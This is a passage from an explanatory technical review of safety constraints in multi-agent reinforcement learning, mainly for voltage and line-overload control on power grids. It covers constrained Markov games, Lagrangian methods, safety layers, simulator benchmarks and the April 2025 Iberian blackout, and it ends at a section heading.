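# Safety limits on multi-agent learning in power grids and public health

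## What multi-agent learning is and what a safety limit means

Multi-agent learning is machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, act on one shared system. Machine learning means fitting a program's behaviour to data or experience instead of writing out its rules by hand. An agent is a program that observes part of the system and chooses actions in it. On an electricity network, an agent might set the output of one battery or switch the lines at a group of substations (the sites where power lines meet). In an epidemic, it might propose restrictions for one region. Each agent's actions change conditions for the others, because power flows through shared wires and the virus spreads between regions.

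Both sectors also have safety limits. Voltage has to stay inside a band, and a drug dose has to stay below a maximum. A safety limit is a bound on the state of the system or on the agents' actions that must hold no matter how much reward the agents lose by keeping it. Much of the technical work consists of putting this requirement into a form that a training procedure can use, and the usual form is weaker than the requirement.

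The field is young in both sectors, though it has a longer record in electricity. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) surveys grid applications from frequency regulation to demand management. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare and expected them to spread to energy management and other critical infrastructure.

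### Three arrangements that share a name

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), agents act on a system and receive a number, called the reward, that measures how good the result is. The training procedure then adjusts each agent so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The problem is multi-agent because each agent's result depends on what the others do. Most of the work on power grids uses MARL.

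In federated learning, several institutions, say ten hospitals, train one model together without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patient records and sends only the changes to the model's internal numbers to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the changes and returns the new version, and the cycle repeats. Unlike the agents in multi-agent learning, the institutions do not act on a shared system during training. They produce one model, often a diagnostic one. The risk they share comes from that model, since a bad update from one hospital can reach the patients of the other nine.

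A language-model panel is a group of agents built on language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. A designer assigns the agents roles (a cardiologist, a sceptic, a chair), they discuss a case, and the panel returns one answer. The agents usually cooperate without learning from one another. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observes that in the best-known systems of language-model agents, a person sets by hand how the agents interact, and the agents share all their information and do not optimise a reward. In some exceptions, researchers train the models together on a joint reward and treat each whole reply as a single action.

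The distinction matters for safety because the mathematics in the rest of this section needs a reward function and a cost function, and a typical panel has neither. Amato reports a 2025 analysis of 1,642 runs across seven frameworks for language-model agents, which found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. The largest share of failures came from how designers had organised the systems rather than from the models. Models have improved a great deal since, but better models may not fix a bad division of labour.

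### State, policy, reward and cost

Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), for example, built a set of simulated power grid test problems in *MARL2GRID-TR*, using the simulation platform of RTE, which runs the French transmission network. The agents make a decision every five minutes.

The state is everything about the grid that affects what happens next, such as the output of every generator, the demand at every point and the condition of every line. An observation is the part of the state that one agent receives, which may be only the readings from its own substations. A policy is the learned rule that turns observations into an action. The reward is a number that measures how well the grid is running. The safety cost is a separate number that measures harm or danger. For example, it could be 1 for every step in which a line carries more than its capacity, and 0 otherwise.

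The cost is kept separate from the reward because subtracting it to get a single training score would require somebody to choose in advance how much reward a violation is worth. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) also point out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that such a weighted sum does not guarantee that the resulting policy keeps the limit.

The model that holds these pieces together is the constrained Markov game. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces it to work by Altman and Shwartz in 2000. It consists of a set of agents, the possible states, the actions open to each agent, the probabilities that lead from one state and joint action to the next state, a reward, one or more safety costs, and a threshold for each cost. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend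 only on the present state and action. The agents' task is then:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and the safety cost at each step, E is the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability, and d is the threshold. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The agents should maximize expected discounted reward while keeping expected discounted cost at or below d.

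Designers still have to decide whether each agent has its own costs or all agents share them. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) let all agents share a reward but give each agent its own costs and thresholds. Marchesini and colleagues make the costs common to all agents, because one local decision can affect the entire grid. Shared costs seem more natural for a power grid, though they make it harder to tell which agent is responsible.

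### The Lagrangian method

Solving this problem directly is hard, so most methods turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian method trains the agents on a penalised reward, r − λc, in which λ (lambda) is the price of one unit of safety cost. Training alternates between two adjustments. With the price fixed, the agents improve their policies on the penalised reward. Then the training program measures the cost that those policies run up and moves the price:

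λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − threshold))

The small positive number η (eta) sets how far the price moves at each update. The price rises when the measured cost is above the threshold, which makes the bracket positive, and falls when the cost is below it. Taking the maximum with zero stops the price from turning negative, which would reward the agents for breaking the limit.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1, η is 0.5 and the price starts at zero. A measured cost of 0.5 raises the price to 0.2. The agents adapt and the cost drops to 0.3, which is still above the threshold, so the price rises to 0.3. If the cost then falls to 0.06, the price falls to 0.28. Kushwaha and colleagues read a high final price as a sign that the agents gave up a lot of reward to meet that limit; a price of zero means the best policy would have met it anyway.

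With a Lagrangian method, agents break the limit in the early rounds while the penalty is still too low, and they learn slowly if it starts too high. Gu and colleagues compared a Lagrangian method with a stricter one, which solves a constrained problem at each update, on simulated robots whose parts were controlled by different agents. Both methods began with unsafe policies and soon learned to satisfy the limits, but the Lagrangian one was less steady at the start. Neither earned more reward than HAPPO, an unconstrained method that violated the limits heavily. The limits may therefore have reduced performance somewhat, even in a setting where the agents could meet them.

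### Limits on the average and limits on every step

The constraint in the game bounds the expected total cost. A limit on every step is stricter, because the cost must stay within its bound at each step, regardless of chance. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a bound on expected cost guarantees nothing about any particular run, and that in practice researchers can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of runs.

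A year holds 105,120 five-minute decisions, so a policy that breaks a limit in 0.1% of them breaks it about 105 times a year. Those violations could be spread out, at one every three and a half days, or happen in a row and last nearly nine hours. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) makes the same point about a single learner, which can satisfy its expected budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour. On a grid, such bursts matter more than isolated violations. In the simulator that Marchesini and colleagues use, a line that stays overloaded for more than three consecutive steps disconnects automatically, and its load moves to other lines.

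Averaging over random outcomes can also hide harm. If 999 simulated years have no violations and one is in violation throughout, the average rate is again 0.1%. Kushwaha and colleagues describe constraints on the worst few per cent of outcomes, which would catch this case, but these constraints do not fit the standard form of the problem and need special algorithms.

Discounting adds a less obvious gap, because later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99, a common value, a steady 0.1% violation rate gives an expected discounted cost of 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, so a designer who wants that rate might set the threshold at 0.1. But a violation one day (288 steps) ahead carries only about 6% of the weight of a violation now. A policy that kept the limit for two and a half days and then broke it at every step would have a discounted cost of about 0.07, which would still meet the threshold. This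 is an extreme case, and starting the training from many different moments makes it less likely, but it is still a good reason to ask for the plain count of violations as well as the discounted cost.

The two kinds of limit coincide in one special case, when the cost can never be negative and the threshold is zero, because every violation must then have zero probability. Marchesini and colleagues set a zero threshold for unmet demand and for grids that split into disconnected parts, but they tolerate a fixed number of line overloads. With a zero threshold, the Lagrange multiplier can never decrease, and training may still end with a few violations.

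Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) argue in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* that limiting an average suits the management of resources where momentary spikes do no harm. It is unsuitable where a single excess can injure someone or destroy equipment.

Safety labels in the literature are loose, so a method's formula is a better guide to its guarantee than its label. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, for example, list the method of Gu and colleagues among those with per-step safety, but Gu and colleagues' definition bounds an expected discounted sum. That method's guarantee holds at every training iteration, meaning every revision of the policy, which is not the same as holding at every moment of operation.

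When limits must hold at every step, designers mostly add a safeguard outside the learned policy. A safety layer replaces a proposed joint action with the nearest one predicted to respect the limits, while a runtime shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions during operation. Other research studies learning directly under such limits. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), staying below the limit at one step cannot make up for exceeding it at another, but the method still permits violations while the agent explores and bounds only their total.

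### What is harder with several agents

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) is about factories, but the three difficulties it describes apply equally to grids and hospitals. Each agent observes only a fraction of the state, the system appears to change as the other agents learn, and a shared reward does not show whose action produced the result.

Partial observation makes the problem grow very quickly. An agent that cannot observe the whole state must choose based on everything it has observed so far, and the number of possible histories multiplies with each step. By Amato's formula, two agents with two possible actions and two possible observations each have 16,384 joint policies over three steps and more than a billion over four. Nobody searches such a space exhaustively, so training produces a policy that did well in the cases that came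 up in training, with no assurance that it is the best or the safest one.

The second difficulty is that the best action for one agent can change as the others learn. Suppose twenty home batteries on one street learn at the same time when to discharge. In the first week few discharge at six in the evening, so a battery that does so supports the voltage and earns a good reward. By the third week all twenty have learned to do it, and the voltage overshoots. The same action is now a mistake, only because the other batteries have changed their behavior. A safety test result therefore applies to the group of policies tested together, and it may no longer hold for any of them after one is retrained.

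It is hard to tell which agent is to blame, even with a full record. Marchesini and colleagues found that agents on their larger grids struggled to connect overloads with their own actions because the penalty came late and covered the whole network. One remedy is to score each agent by the difference its action made, which requires estimating what would have happened without that action. Kushwaha and colleagues consider a general solution an open research problem.

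Actions that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that both decide to cross a junction, each without information about the other. Power grids have many similar cases. A transformer rated at 100 kilowatts can safely supply one 7-kilowatt car charger, but twenty of them together draw 140 kilowatts. On the larger grids of Marchesini and colleagues, actions that relieved nearby lines often overloaded distant ones. Hammond and colleagues worry more generally that errors acceptable in isolation can compound across a network of agents.

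Dividing a shared limit among the agents can also be difficult. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues simulated buildings that had to keep their combined demand under a grid cap. Without coordination, the buildings stayed under the cap only by postponing their demand indefinitely. When neighbouring agents exchanged only their current value of λ, they reached a common price and met their demand while staying under the cap, in simulations with up to 1,000 agents. This result assumes that one agent's actions do not alter another's state, which is plausible for thermostats but false for voltage.

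The most common response to these difficulties is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a component called a critic receives the full state and all the agents' actions, and estimates how good the joint action was. Because the critic receives every agent's actions, changes in the other agents' behaviour no longer look like unexplained noise. Each agent's policy takes only local observations as input, so the designer can discard the critic after training and the agents can run without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a design principle that many algorithms share. Amato contrasts it with fully central control, which needs fast, reliable communication and scales badly, and with agents that learn entirely separately.

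This arrangement suits a grid whose controllers cannot wait for a central computer. The drawback is that no component checks the agents' joint action during operation unless the designer adds one, along with the communication links it needs. Without one, coordination depends on what the agents learned in training and may fail in situations that the training did not include.

### What counts as harm, and why the live system cannot be the classroom

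In power grids, the harms are physical and mostly measurable. Voltage or current outside its safe range can damage equipment and, at worst, cause a blackout. Grid simulators therefore assign costs to overloaded lines, customers losing power, and parts of the network becoming disconnected from the rest.

Harm is harder to quantify in health. Kushwaha and colleagues give two examples of limits that fit the mathematics well: a maximum dose at each treatment and an upper bound on the probability of death. A missed diagnosis fits less well because it may be discovered years later or never. Unfair rationing of ventilators or vaccines fits worst because people disagree about what would be fair. Averages across patients can mislead, just as averages over time do. A diagnostic system that misses 2% of cases overall may miss 10% in a group that makes up a fifth of the patients and none among the rest.

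A reinforcement learning agent learns by making mistakes and being penalized for them, and it makes the most mistakes early in training. On a live power grid or hospital ward, those mistakes would be blackouts and deaths. Training there would also take too long. Training runs in simulators take millions of steps, and three million steps of five minutes each would last more than 28 years. Kushwaha and colleagues list learning without ever violating a safety limit as an unsolved problem. The known methods need either a reliable model of the system beforehand or exploration so cautious that the agent may never find a good policy.

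Developers therefore train in simulators or on recorded data. Agents can fail any number of times in a simulator, but simulators are incomplete. The one behind MARL2GRID-TR, for example, omits very fast electrical transients and the detailed behaviour of protection equipment. Recorded data comes from the real world, but it includes only the actions people took. If no doctor in the data withheld a certain drug, the learner has to guess what withholding it would do, and Amato notes that it cannot correct such guesses without further trials. Adding agents makes this worse because each one multiplies the number of possible joint actions, while the amount of recorded data stays the same. Marchesini and colleagues, who developed their benchmark with grid operators, state that agents trained on it cannot be deployed directly in operational power grids.

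## Keeping voltage within limits on local networks with rooftop solar

A feeder is the line that carries electricity from a substation to the streets around it. Engineers built most feeders for power that flows one way, so voltage is highest at the substation and drops a little at each house. Around midday, rooftop panels can produce more power than the street consumes. The surplus then flows back towards the substation, and voltage at the far end of the feeder rises above voltage at the start. In the evening, when the panels stop producing and people cook and charge their cars, voltage at the far end can fall too low instead.

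Engineers state voltage in "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual allowance as 5% either way, or 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. On a 230-volt supply, that is 218.5 to 241.5 volts.

### Why solar raises voltage and how inverters lower it

In the supplement to their paper, Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to a single line with a solar plant at the end. The rise in voltage along the line is approximately:

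rise ≈ (r·p + x·q) / v

Here p is the active power that the plant exports, which runs appliances, and q is the reactive power it exports, which swings back and forth between the plant and the network and does no net work. The line has resistance r and reactance x (its opposition to changes in current), and v is the voltage at the plant. More sunshine raises p and therefore the voltage. The inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into alternating current, can absorb reactive power by shifting the timing of its current. This makes q negative, so the second term cancels part of the first.

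Suppose v is close to 1, r is 0.06, x is 0.03 and the plant exports one unit of active power. The voltage rises by 0.06, to 1.06 if the substation is at 1.00. Absorbing a third of a unit of reactive power lowers it to 1.05, the edge of the band. But reactive power also heats the line, and because losses are proportional to p² + q², they go up by about 11%. To cancel the rise completely, the inverter would have to absorb two units, and losses would be five times as high as with no reactive power.

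The inverter could not absorb that much reactive power anyway. Wang and colleagues assume inverters with 20% more capacity than their panels' maximum output. At full sun, such an inverter can absorb about 0.66 units of reactive power (the square root of 1.2² − 1²), which lowers the voltage by only 0.02. Reactive power has a fairly weak effect on voltage in local networks because their resistance is high relative to their reactance. Keeping voltage within the band also conflicts with minimising losses, even on one line.

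Network companies' older tools for controlling voltage include transformers with adjustable settings and banks of capacitors. These are usually at the substation, where they have little effect on the far end of the line, and they respond too slowly to correct the voltage changes caused by passing clouds. Under droop control, each inverter follows a fixed rule: the higher the voltage at its own terminals, the more reactive power it absorbs. This needs no communication, but it does not account for power losses or conditions elsewhere on the network. In optimal power flow, a central computer calculates the best settings for every inverter, but it needs an accurate model of the network and may take too long to run in real time. Wang and colleagues hoped that multi-agent reinforcement learning could coordinate the inverters without such a model and still react quickly.

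### The 2021 benchmark

An open simulator usually called MAPDN, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, has three test networks. The smallest has 33 buses (the points where lines, loads and generators connect) and 6 agents, the middle one 141 buses and 22 agents, and the largest 322 buses and 38 agents. Each agent controls one solar inverter. Every three minutes, the agent receives measurements from its own region and chooses how much reactive power to supply or absorb, as a fraction of what the inverter can manage at that moment.

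The demand data covers three years of consumption by 232 Portuguese customers, and the solar data comes from Elia, the Belgian grid operator. Rated solar output is 2.5 to 4 times rated demand, which makes the test hard. But the test may be too easy in one respect, because the demand data lacks real swings within each quarter of an hour. The original readings were 15 minutes apart, and Wang and colleagues filled in the steps between them by interpolating and adding random noise. The simulator also handles overloads leniently. If the agents exceed the network's loading capacity, it returns to the previous state, ends the run and gives a large penalty.

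The reward subtracts a penalty for voltage deviation and a smaller one for reactive power. The voltage limit is therefore only one term in a weighted sum, and the designers fixed its weight in advance. The main safety metric is the control rate, the share of time steps in which every bus is within the voltage limits. A day has 480 steps, so a control rate of 95% means that at least one bus is outside the limits for 24 steps, or 72 minutes. The metric does not measure how far outside the limits the voltage goes. Wang and colleagues also measured power losses.

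The researchers compared seven learning algorithms. MADDPG and MATD3, which both use centralised training with decentralised execution, generally did well on all three networks. MAPPO and IPPO, which had done well in games, did poorly. The results also depended heavily on the shape of the voltage penalty. A penalty proportional to the deviation worked best on the smallest network, a bowl-shaped one on the middle network and a squared one on the largest, although all three have the same aim. A designer moving to a new network would probably have to choose the penalty again.

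Wang and colleagues compared the learned agents with two older methods, droop control and optimal power flow, by following one difficult bus on each network through a summer day and a winter day. On the 33-bus network, every method kept the voltage within the band, and the agents lost less power than droop control but more than optimal power flow. Wang and colleagues add that their droop settings may not have been the best ones. On the 141-bus network in summer, the agents let the voltage leave the band between 20:00 and 22:00. On the 322-bus network in summer, only droop control kept the voltage within the band, while the agents and optimal power flow both failed from 10:00 to 14:00, when solar output was highest. In winter, the agents on that network lowered a voltage that needed no correction almost to the lower limit. Wang and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned something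 like droop control without significantly outperforming it, and that in some cases they did worse.

### A safety layer over the joint action

Shi, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer for Active Voltage Control*, put a check between the agents and the simulated network. They first let agents act at random in MAPDN and trained a neural network on the results to predict the next voltage at every bus from all the agents' observations and actions. In operation, the safety layer collects the proposed actions and predicts the voltages. If every prediction is inside the band, the actions go ahead. Otherwise the layer solves this problem:

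minimise ½‖Δa‖²

subject to 0.95 + δ ≤ V + JΔa ≤ 1.05 − δ at every bus

Δa is the list of changes to the agents' actions, which the first line makes as small as possible. V is the list of predicted voltages. J is a table of sensitivities, which gives the effect of each inverter's action on the voltage at each bus. It comes from the same neural network. The margin δ narrows the band to leave room for error. This calculation is called a projection. Adding the effects together works only for small changes. Shi and colleagues justify the approximation by observing that voltages in MAPDN drift slowly over the boundary rather than jump.

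A small example shows why several agents need such a layer. Suppose the voltage at the end of a feeder is 1.06 and four inverters each apply a correction of 0.03. One correction would be enough, bringing the voltage to 1.03. But all four act at once, so the voltage falls by 0.12 to 0.94, below the band.

Writing c₁ to c₄ for the corrections and leaving out the margin, the safety layer has to solve:

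minimise (c₁ − 0.03)² + (c₂ − 0.03)² + (c₃ − 0.03)² + (c₄ − 0.03)²

subject to 0.95 ≤ 1.06 − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) ≤ 1.05

The corrections can add up to at most 0.11, so the layer has to remove 0.01 from the total. It minimizes the sum of the squared changes, which is smallest when the reduction is split evenly, so it takes 0.0025 from each of the four inverters. Each correction shrinks to 0.0275 and the voltage ends at 0.95.

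That is exactly on the limit. The safe action nearest to an unsafe one always lies on the boundary, so any prediction error in the wrong direction causes a violation. If the inverters are 10% more effective than predicted, the four corrections lower the voltage by 0.121 instead of 0.11, and it falls to 0.939. With a margin of 0.01, the layer's target would have been 0.96, and each correction would have shrunk to 0.025. The same 10% error would then have brought the voltage to 0.95, just inside the band, but a 15% error would have brought it to 0.945, below the limit.

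The margin helps only if the layer changes the agents' actions. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the layer solves the problem only when a predicted voltage is outside the band. If it predicts 0.951 and the actual voltage is 0.945, the agents' actions go through unchanged. The projection as they write it also has no limit on the inverters' capacity, so it could require more reactive power than they can absorb.

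In simulation, the layer still helped on every network. Shi and colleagues added it to agents trained with MADDPG and tested them on ten days from each month of the year. On the 33-bus network, the protected agents reached a control rate of about 95% in almost every month, which no unprotected algorithm did. On the 322-bus network, where the unprotected algorithms had very low control rates from May to August, the protected agents reached about 80%. This is a large improvement, but it means at least one bus is still outside the voltage band for nearly five hours a day.

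The safety layer needs measurements from the whole network and a fast link back to every inverter, which removes much of the appeal of local control. Shi and colleagues therefore also used the layer's corrections to train the agents, so that they could later run on local measurements alone. These agents did at least as well as the safety layer on the two smaller networks. On the largest network they did worse than the layer, though still better than plain MADDPG in almost every month.

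### Training with the voltage limit as a constraint

Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, built the limit into training instead. Their agents earn reward only for using little reactive power. Voltage violations are counted separately, and a Lagrangian method adjusts how heavily they are penalized. The method is new in using two neural networks to estimate violations. One estimates long-run violations and guides the agents' policies, and the other estimates violations in a single step and sets the penalty weight. Qu and colleagues separated them because long-run estimates tend to be too low, which lets the penalty weight fall too early. When they used the long-run estimate for both purposes, the agents reached a high control rate midway through training and then lost it.

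They also tried several ways of scoring a violation. The most literal, a cost of 1 whenever any bus was outside the band and 0 otherwise, worked on the smallest network but gave agents too little guidance on the larger two. A stepped cost worked best overall: 0 if every bus was inside the band, 0.5 if at least 90% were, and 1 otherwise.

The table gives the approximate control rates that Qu and colleagues report, with the hours per day when at least one bus would be outside the band.

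| Network | MADDPG | Safety layer | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses, 6 agents | 92% (1.9 hours) | 95% (1.2 hours) | close to 100% |
| 141 buses, 22 agents | 90% (2.4 hours) | 95% (1.2 hours) | close to 100% |
| 322 buses, 38 agents | 75% (6 hours) | 85% (3.6 hours) | 90% (2.4 hours) |

The gap between the last two columns is less certain than it looks. Qu and colleagues took the safety-layer figures from the earlier paper rather than running that method themselves, and they used five test days at a time, while Shi and colleagues used 120 spread over the year. Results on the largest network also varied a lot between training runs. More importantly, neither group compared its method with droop control, the simple rule that inverters can already follow, even though it was the only method that kept voltage within limits on that network's summer day in 2021. Beating droop control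 would be a stronger result than beating MADDPG.

The extra safety added little power loss. On the 33-bus network, the constrained agents used slightly more reactive power than the others and had middling line losses. On the 141-bus network, their reactive power use and line losses were both close to the lowest of any method. On the largest network, all the methods had small and similar losses. Shi and colleagues give no figures for losses.

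Training allowed some violations. Qu and colleagues scaled the cost to run from −1 to 1 and set the limit at −0.5. If that scaling is linear, the limit corresponds to an average cost of 0.25 on the original scale from 0 to 1. The agents on the smaller networks kept their average cost well below this limit, although the training objective did not require it. There is no further check on the agents' actions during operation.

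In more recent simulations, agents have had less information. In *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026), Huang, Fan and colleagues trained agents for four car-charging stations on a 33-bus network. Each station received voltages and loads only from its own bus and the adjacent ones. The main danger here was low voltage, because charging draws power. Huang and colleagues report about 45% less voltage violation than with standard algorithms. Over 100 test runs, the reduction was 31% against the best of the three alternatives and 55% against the worst. The remaining violation averaged 0.0042 per unit per five-minute step, so voltages still went outside the limits. This measure reflects the size of violations as well as how often they occur, so it cannot be compared with the control rates in the table.

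Scale is another problem, since one town can have thousands of solar roofs. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues compared four earlier constrained methods for agents that affect one another's states, as inverters do, and the largest experiment with any of these methods had 20 agents. Qu and colleagues tested up to 38 agents, and their control rate dropped at 38.

### Claims of guaranteed safety

*A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (2024) credits decentralised learned control with "guaranteed safety constraints" and low communication needs. Any such guarantee depends on assumptions, and it may cover something other than voltage limits.

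*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) is an example of the second problem. Its method guarantees that the controllers stabilise the system, so voltages settle after a disturbance. This is valuable because, as the paper reports, learned controllers without the guarantee can make a system unstable. But a stable voltage can still be outside the band, for example at 1.06 per unit. The tests used a simulated 33-bus feeder.

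A team at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, went further and claimed 100% safety. *Deep Learning AI Targets Renewable Voltage Instability* (Cuthrell, 2024) describes the team's multi-agent method, which restricts agents to actions within the network's physical constraints. The agents then need only local measurements and no real-time communication. The team found no voltage violations on a modified 33-bus system and also demonstrated the method on real hardware in a microgrid, a small self-contained network. The hardware test is stronger evidence than simulation alone because real converters have delays and measurement errors that a simulator may leave out.

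Restricting agents to safe actions is still a laboratory technique. It requires knowing which actions are safe, which depends on the wiring, the loads and the settings of other equipment. Network companies often have poor records of their low-voltage lines, and a utility may switch a street to another feeder for repairs. If the agents aren't told, their restrictions may no longer match the network. A test with no violations is also limited evidence of safety. If a simulated day of 480 steps passes without one, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence, treating the steps as independent), or about nine minutes a day. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring steps resemble each other.

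None of the results so far comes from live feeders that serve customers. A later section covers a live trial of learned voltage control in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, alongside the control-room systems.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A real overvoltage event can unfold much faster than anything in MAPDN. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, had a panel of 49 experts investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that several weaknesses in voltage control combined to cause the blackout, with no single root cause.

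In the half hour before the collapse, power on the European grid twice began to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which left many lines lightly loaded. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, so voltages rose, though they were still within Spain's operating limits.

According to the panel's account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 megawatts shortly after 12:32. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their active output, regardless of voltage. When output fell, they absorbed less, and voltage rose further. Some smaller wind and solar plants also cut their output or disconnected, and rooftop systems began to switch themselves off because the voltage was too high.

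Then larger plants disconnected. A transformer near Granada tripped at 12:32:57 and cut off 355 megawatts of generation. The grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 more across several provinces within the next two seconds. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe, and within about five seconds their links to France had disconnected.

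The existing automatic schemes were designed for a shortage of generation. They disconnected customers, which does not lower a voltage that is too high. Spain could have used more of its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. About 58% of this capacity was connected at 12:32, but operators had to switch in the rest by hand and did not have enough time. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, about 1.09 per unit, while other countries stopped at 420, or 1.05. This left almost no margin for error, because some plants were required to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, and some had protection settings that tripped them at lower voltages.

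Learned control did not cause the blackout. The panel's root-cause tree contains fixed-ratio renewable plants, conventional generators that gave too little voltage support, manual reactors and badly set protection, but no machine-learning system. The panel could not explain every disconnection because, as pv magazine reported, some fault records were missing, but the main mechanism is clear without them. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that much higher inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

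The blackout happened mainly on the transmission network, so it is not a direct test of agents on a local feeder. In Spain, high voltage switched off generators, and losing them raised the voltage further. The MAPDN benchmark leaves out this feedback. It takes each plant's active output from recorded data, so solar plants keep producing however high the voltage goes. A violation lowers the score, and the next step begins with all the generators still running. A control rate from MAPDN therefore does not show whether a group of agents would stop such a cascade or make it worse. Testing this would require a simulator that includes the inverters' protection settings and runs in steps much shorter than MAPDN's three minutes, since the whole collapse took less than half that time.

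ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) recommends that generators respond to voltage directly instead of following a fixed ratio, that operators switch shunt reactors automatically, and that small solar systems stay connected through short spells of high voltage. It describes these solutions as already technologically deployable. Well-tuned conventional automation is therefore the fair comparison for learned inverter control, but the studies built on MAPDN have mostly compared their agents with other learned agents.

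## Rerouting power on the transmission network

The Iberian grid collapsed because of high voltage, but most research on learned control of transmission networks deals with lines that carry too much power. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that an overloaded line heats up and can sag dangerously close to the ground. Disconnecting the line protects it, but its power then moves to the remaining lines and may overload them too. In the worst case, one line after another disconnects until customers lose power.

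### Two ways to relieve a line

Power divides among all the available lines according to their electrical properties, so operators cannot assign it a route directly. To reduce the power on one line, an operator has to change either the sources or the available routes.

In redispatch, the operator relieves an overloaded line by asking a power station on one side of it to produce less and a station on the other side to produce more. This works reliably, but the operator has to pay for it, and the replacement power usually costs more. Cutting back wind and solar output, known as curtailment, has a similar effect and also requires compensation.

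The operator can reroute power by disconnecting a line or by splitting a substation in two. A typical substation in these studies has two busbars, the metal bars to which lines, generators and loads connect. When everything connects to one bar, power that arrives on any line can leave on any other. If the operator moves some of the connections to the second bar, the substation acts as two separate junctions, and the power flows change across the network.

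Switching costs little because the circuit breakers are already in place. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, note that breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations, but a policy that used the same breaker at every five-minute step would reach 30,000 operations in 104 days. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a set of test problems for a single learned controller, mention an unsettled debate about how often equipment can switch without wearing out. Han and colleagues also point out that moving between two layouts is itself a problem. It may take several switches, and the grid has to keep working in every layout in between.

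### The N−1 rule

A line can fail at any moment, so transmission operators do more than keep every line within its capacity. They follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. N stands for all the elements in service.

Suppose three identical lines, each with a capacity of 100 megawatts, carry 240 megawatts between two cities. Each line carries 80, which is within its capacity. If one fails, the other two carry 120 each and are 20% over capacity. If one of those then disconnects, the last line has to carry all 240. To satisfy the N−1 rule, the operator has to limit the total to 200 megawatts, for example by redispatching 40. This leaves a third of the combined capacity unused.

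Switching can recover some of that capacity. An operator can plan a switching action to take after a particular failure. The grid then meets the rule, provided that the action works and happens before the remaining lines overheat.

### Why the choices multiply

In MARL2GRID-TR, Marchesini and colleagues use the example of a substation with four lines, two generators and one load. Each of these seven elements can connect to either of two busbars, which gives 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Because the busbars are interchangeable, only 64 of these differ electrically. One of the 64 connects everything to a single busbar, and the other 63 split the substation.

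Many of the 63 splits are useless or risky. Seven leave generators or the load on a bar with no line, which cuts them off at once. Another 32 leave one bar with a single line, so if that line failed, anything else on the bar would be cut off. Only 24 have at least two lines on each bar. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, de Mol, Barbieri and colleagues (2025) keep only splits of this kind and call the property structural N−1 security. On a test grid with 14 substations, their filter reduces the possible substation changes from 178 to 73, and the possible layouts of the whole grid from 390 billion to about 330,000.

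The filter is weaker than the N−1 rule. It ensures that everything stays connected after a line fails, but not that the remaining lines can carry the load.

Each extra element doubles the number of arrangements, so a substation with 17 elements has 65,535 splits. If there are 178 possible changes at each step, making a decision every five minutes for an hour allows about 10²⁷ sequences, ignoring any waiting times between switches. Conventional optimisation can handle parts of this problem, but van der Sar and colleagues report that existing methods are slow, cover only a few substations, simplify the physics or treat each moment separately. These limitations are the main reason for trying reinforcement learning.

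### The contests and their simulator

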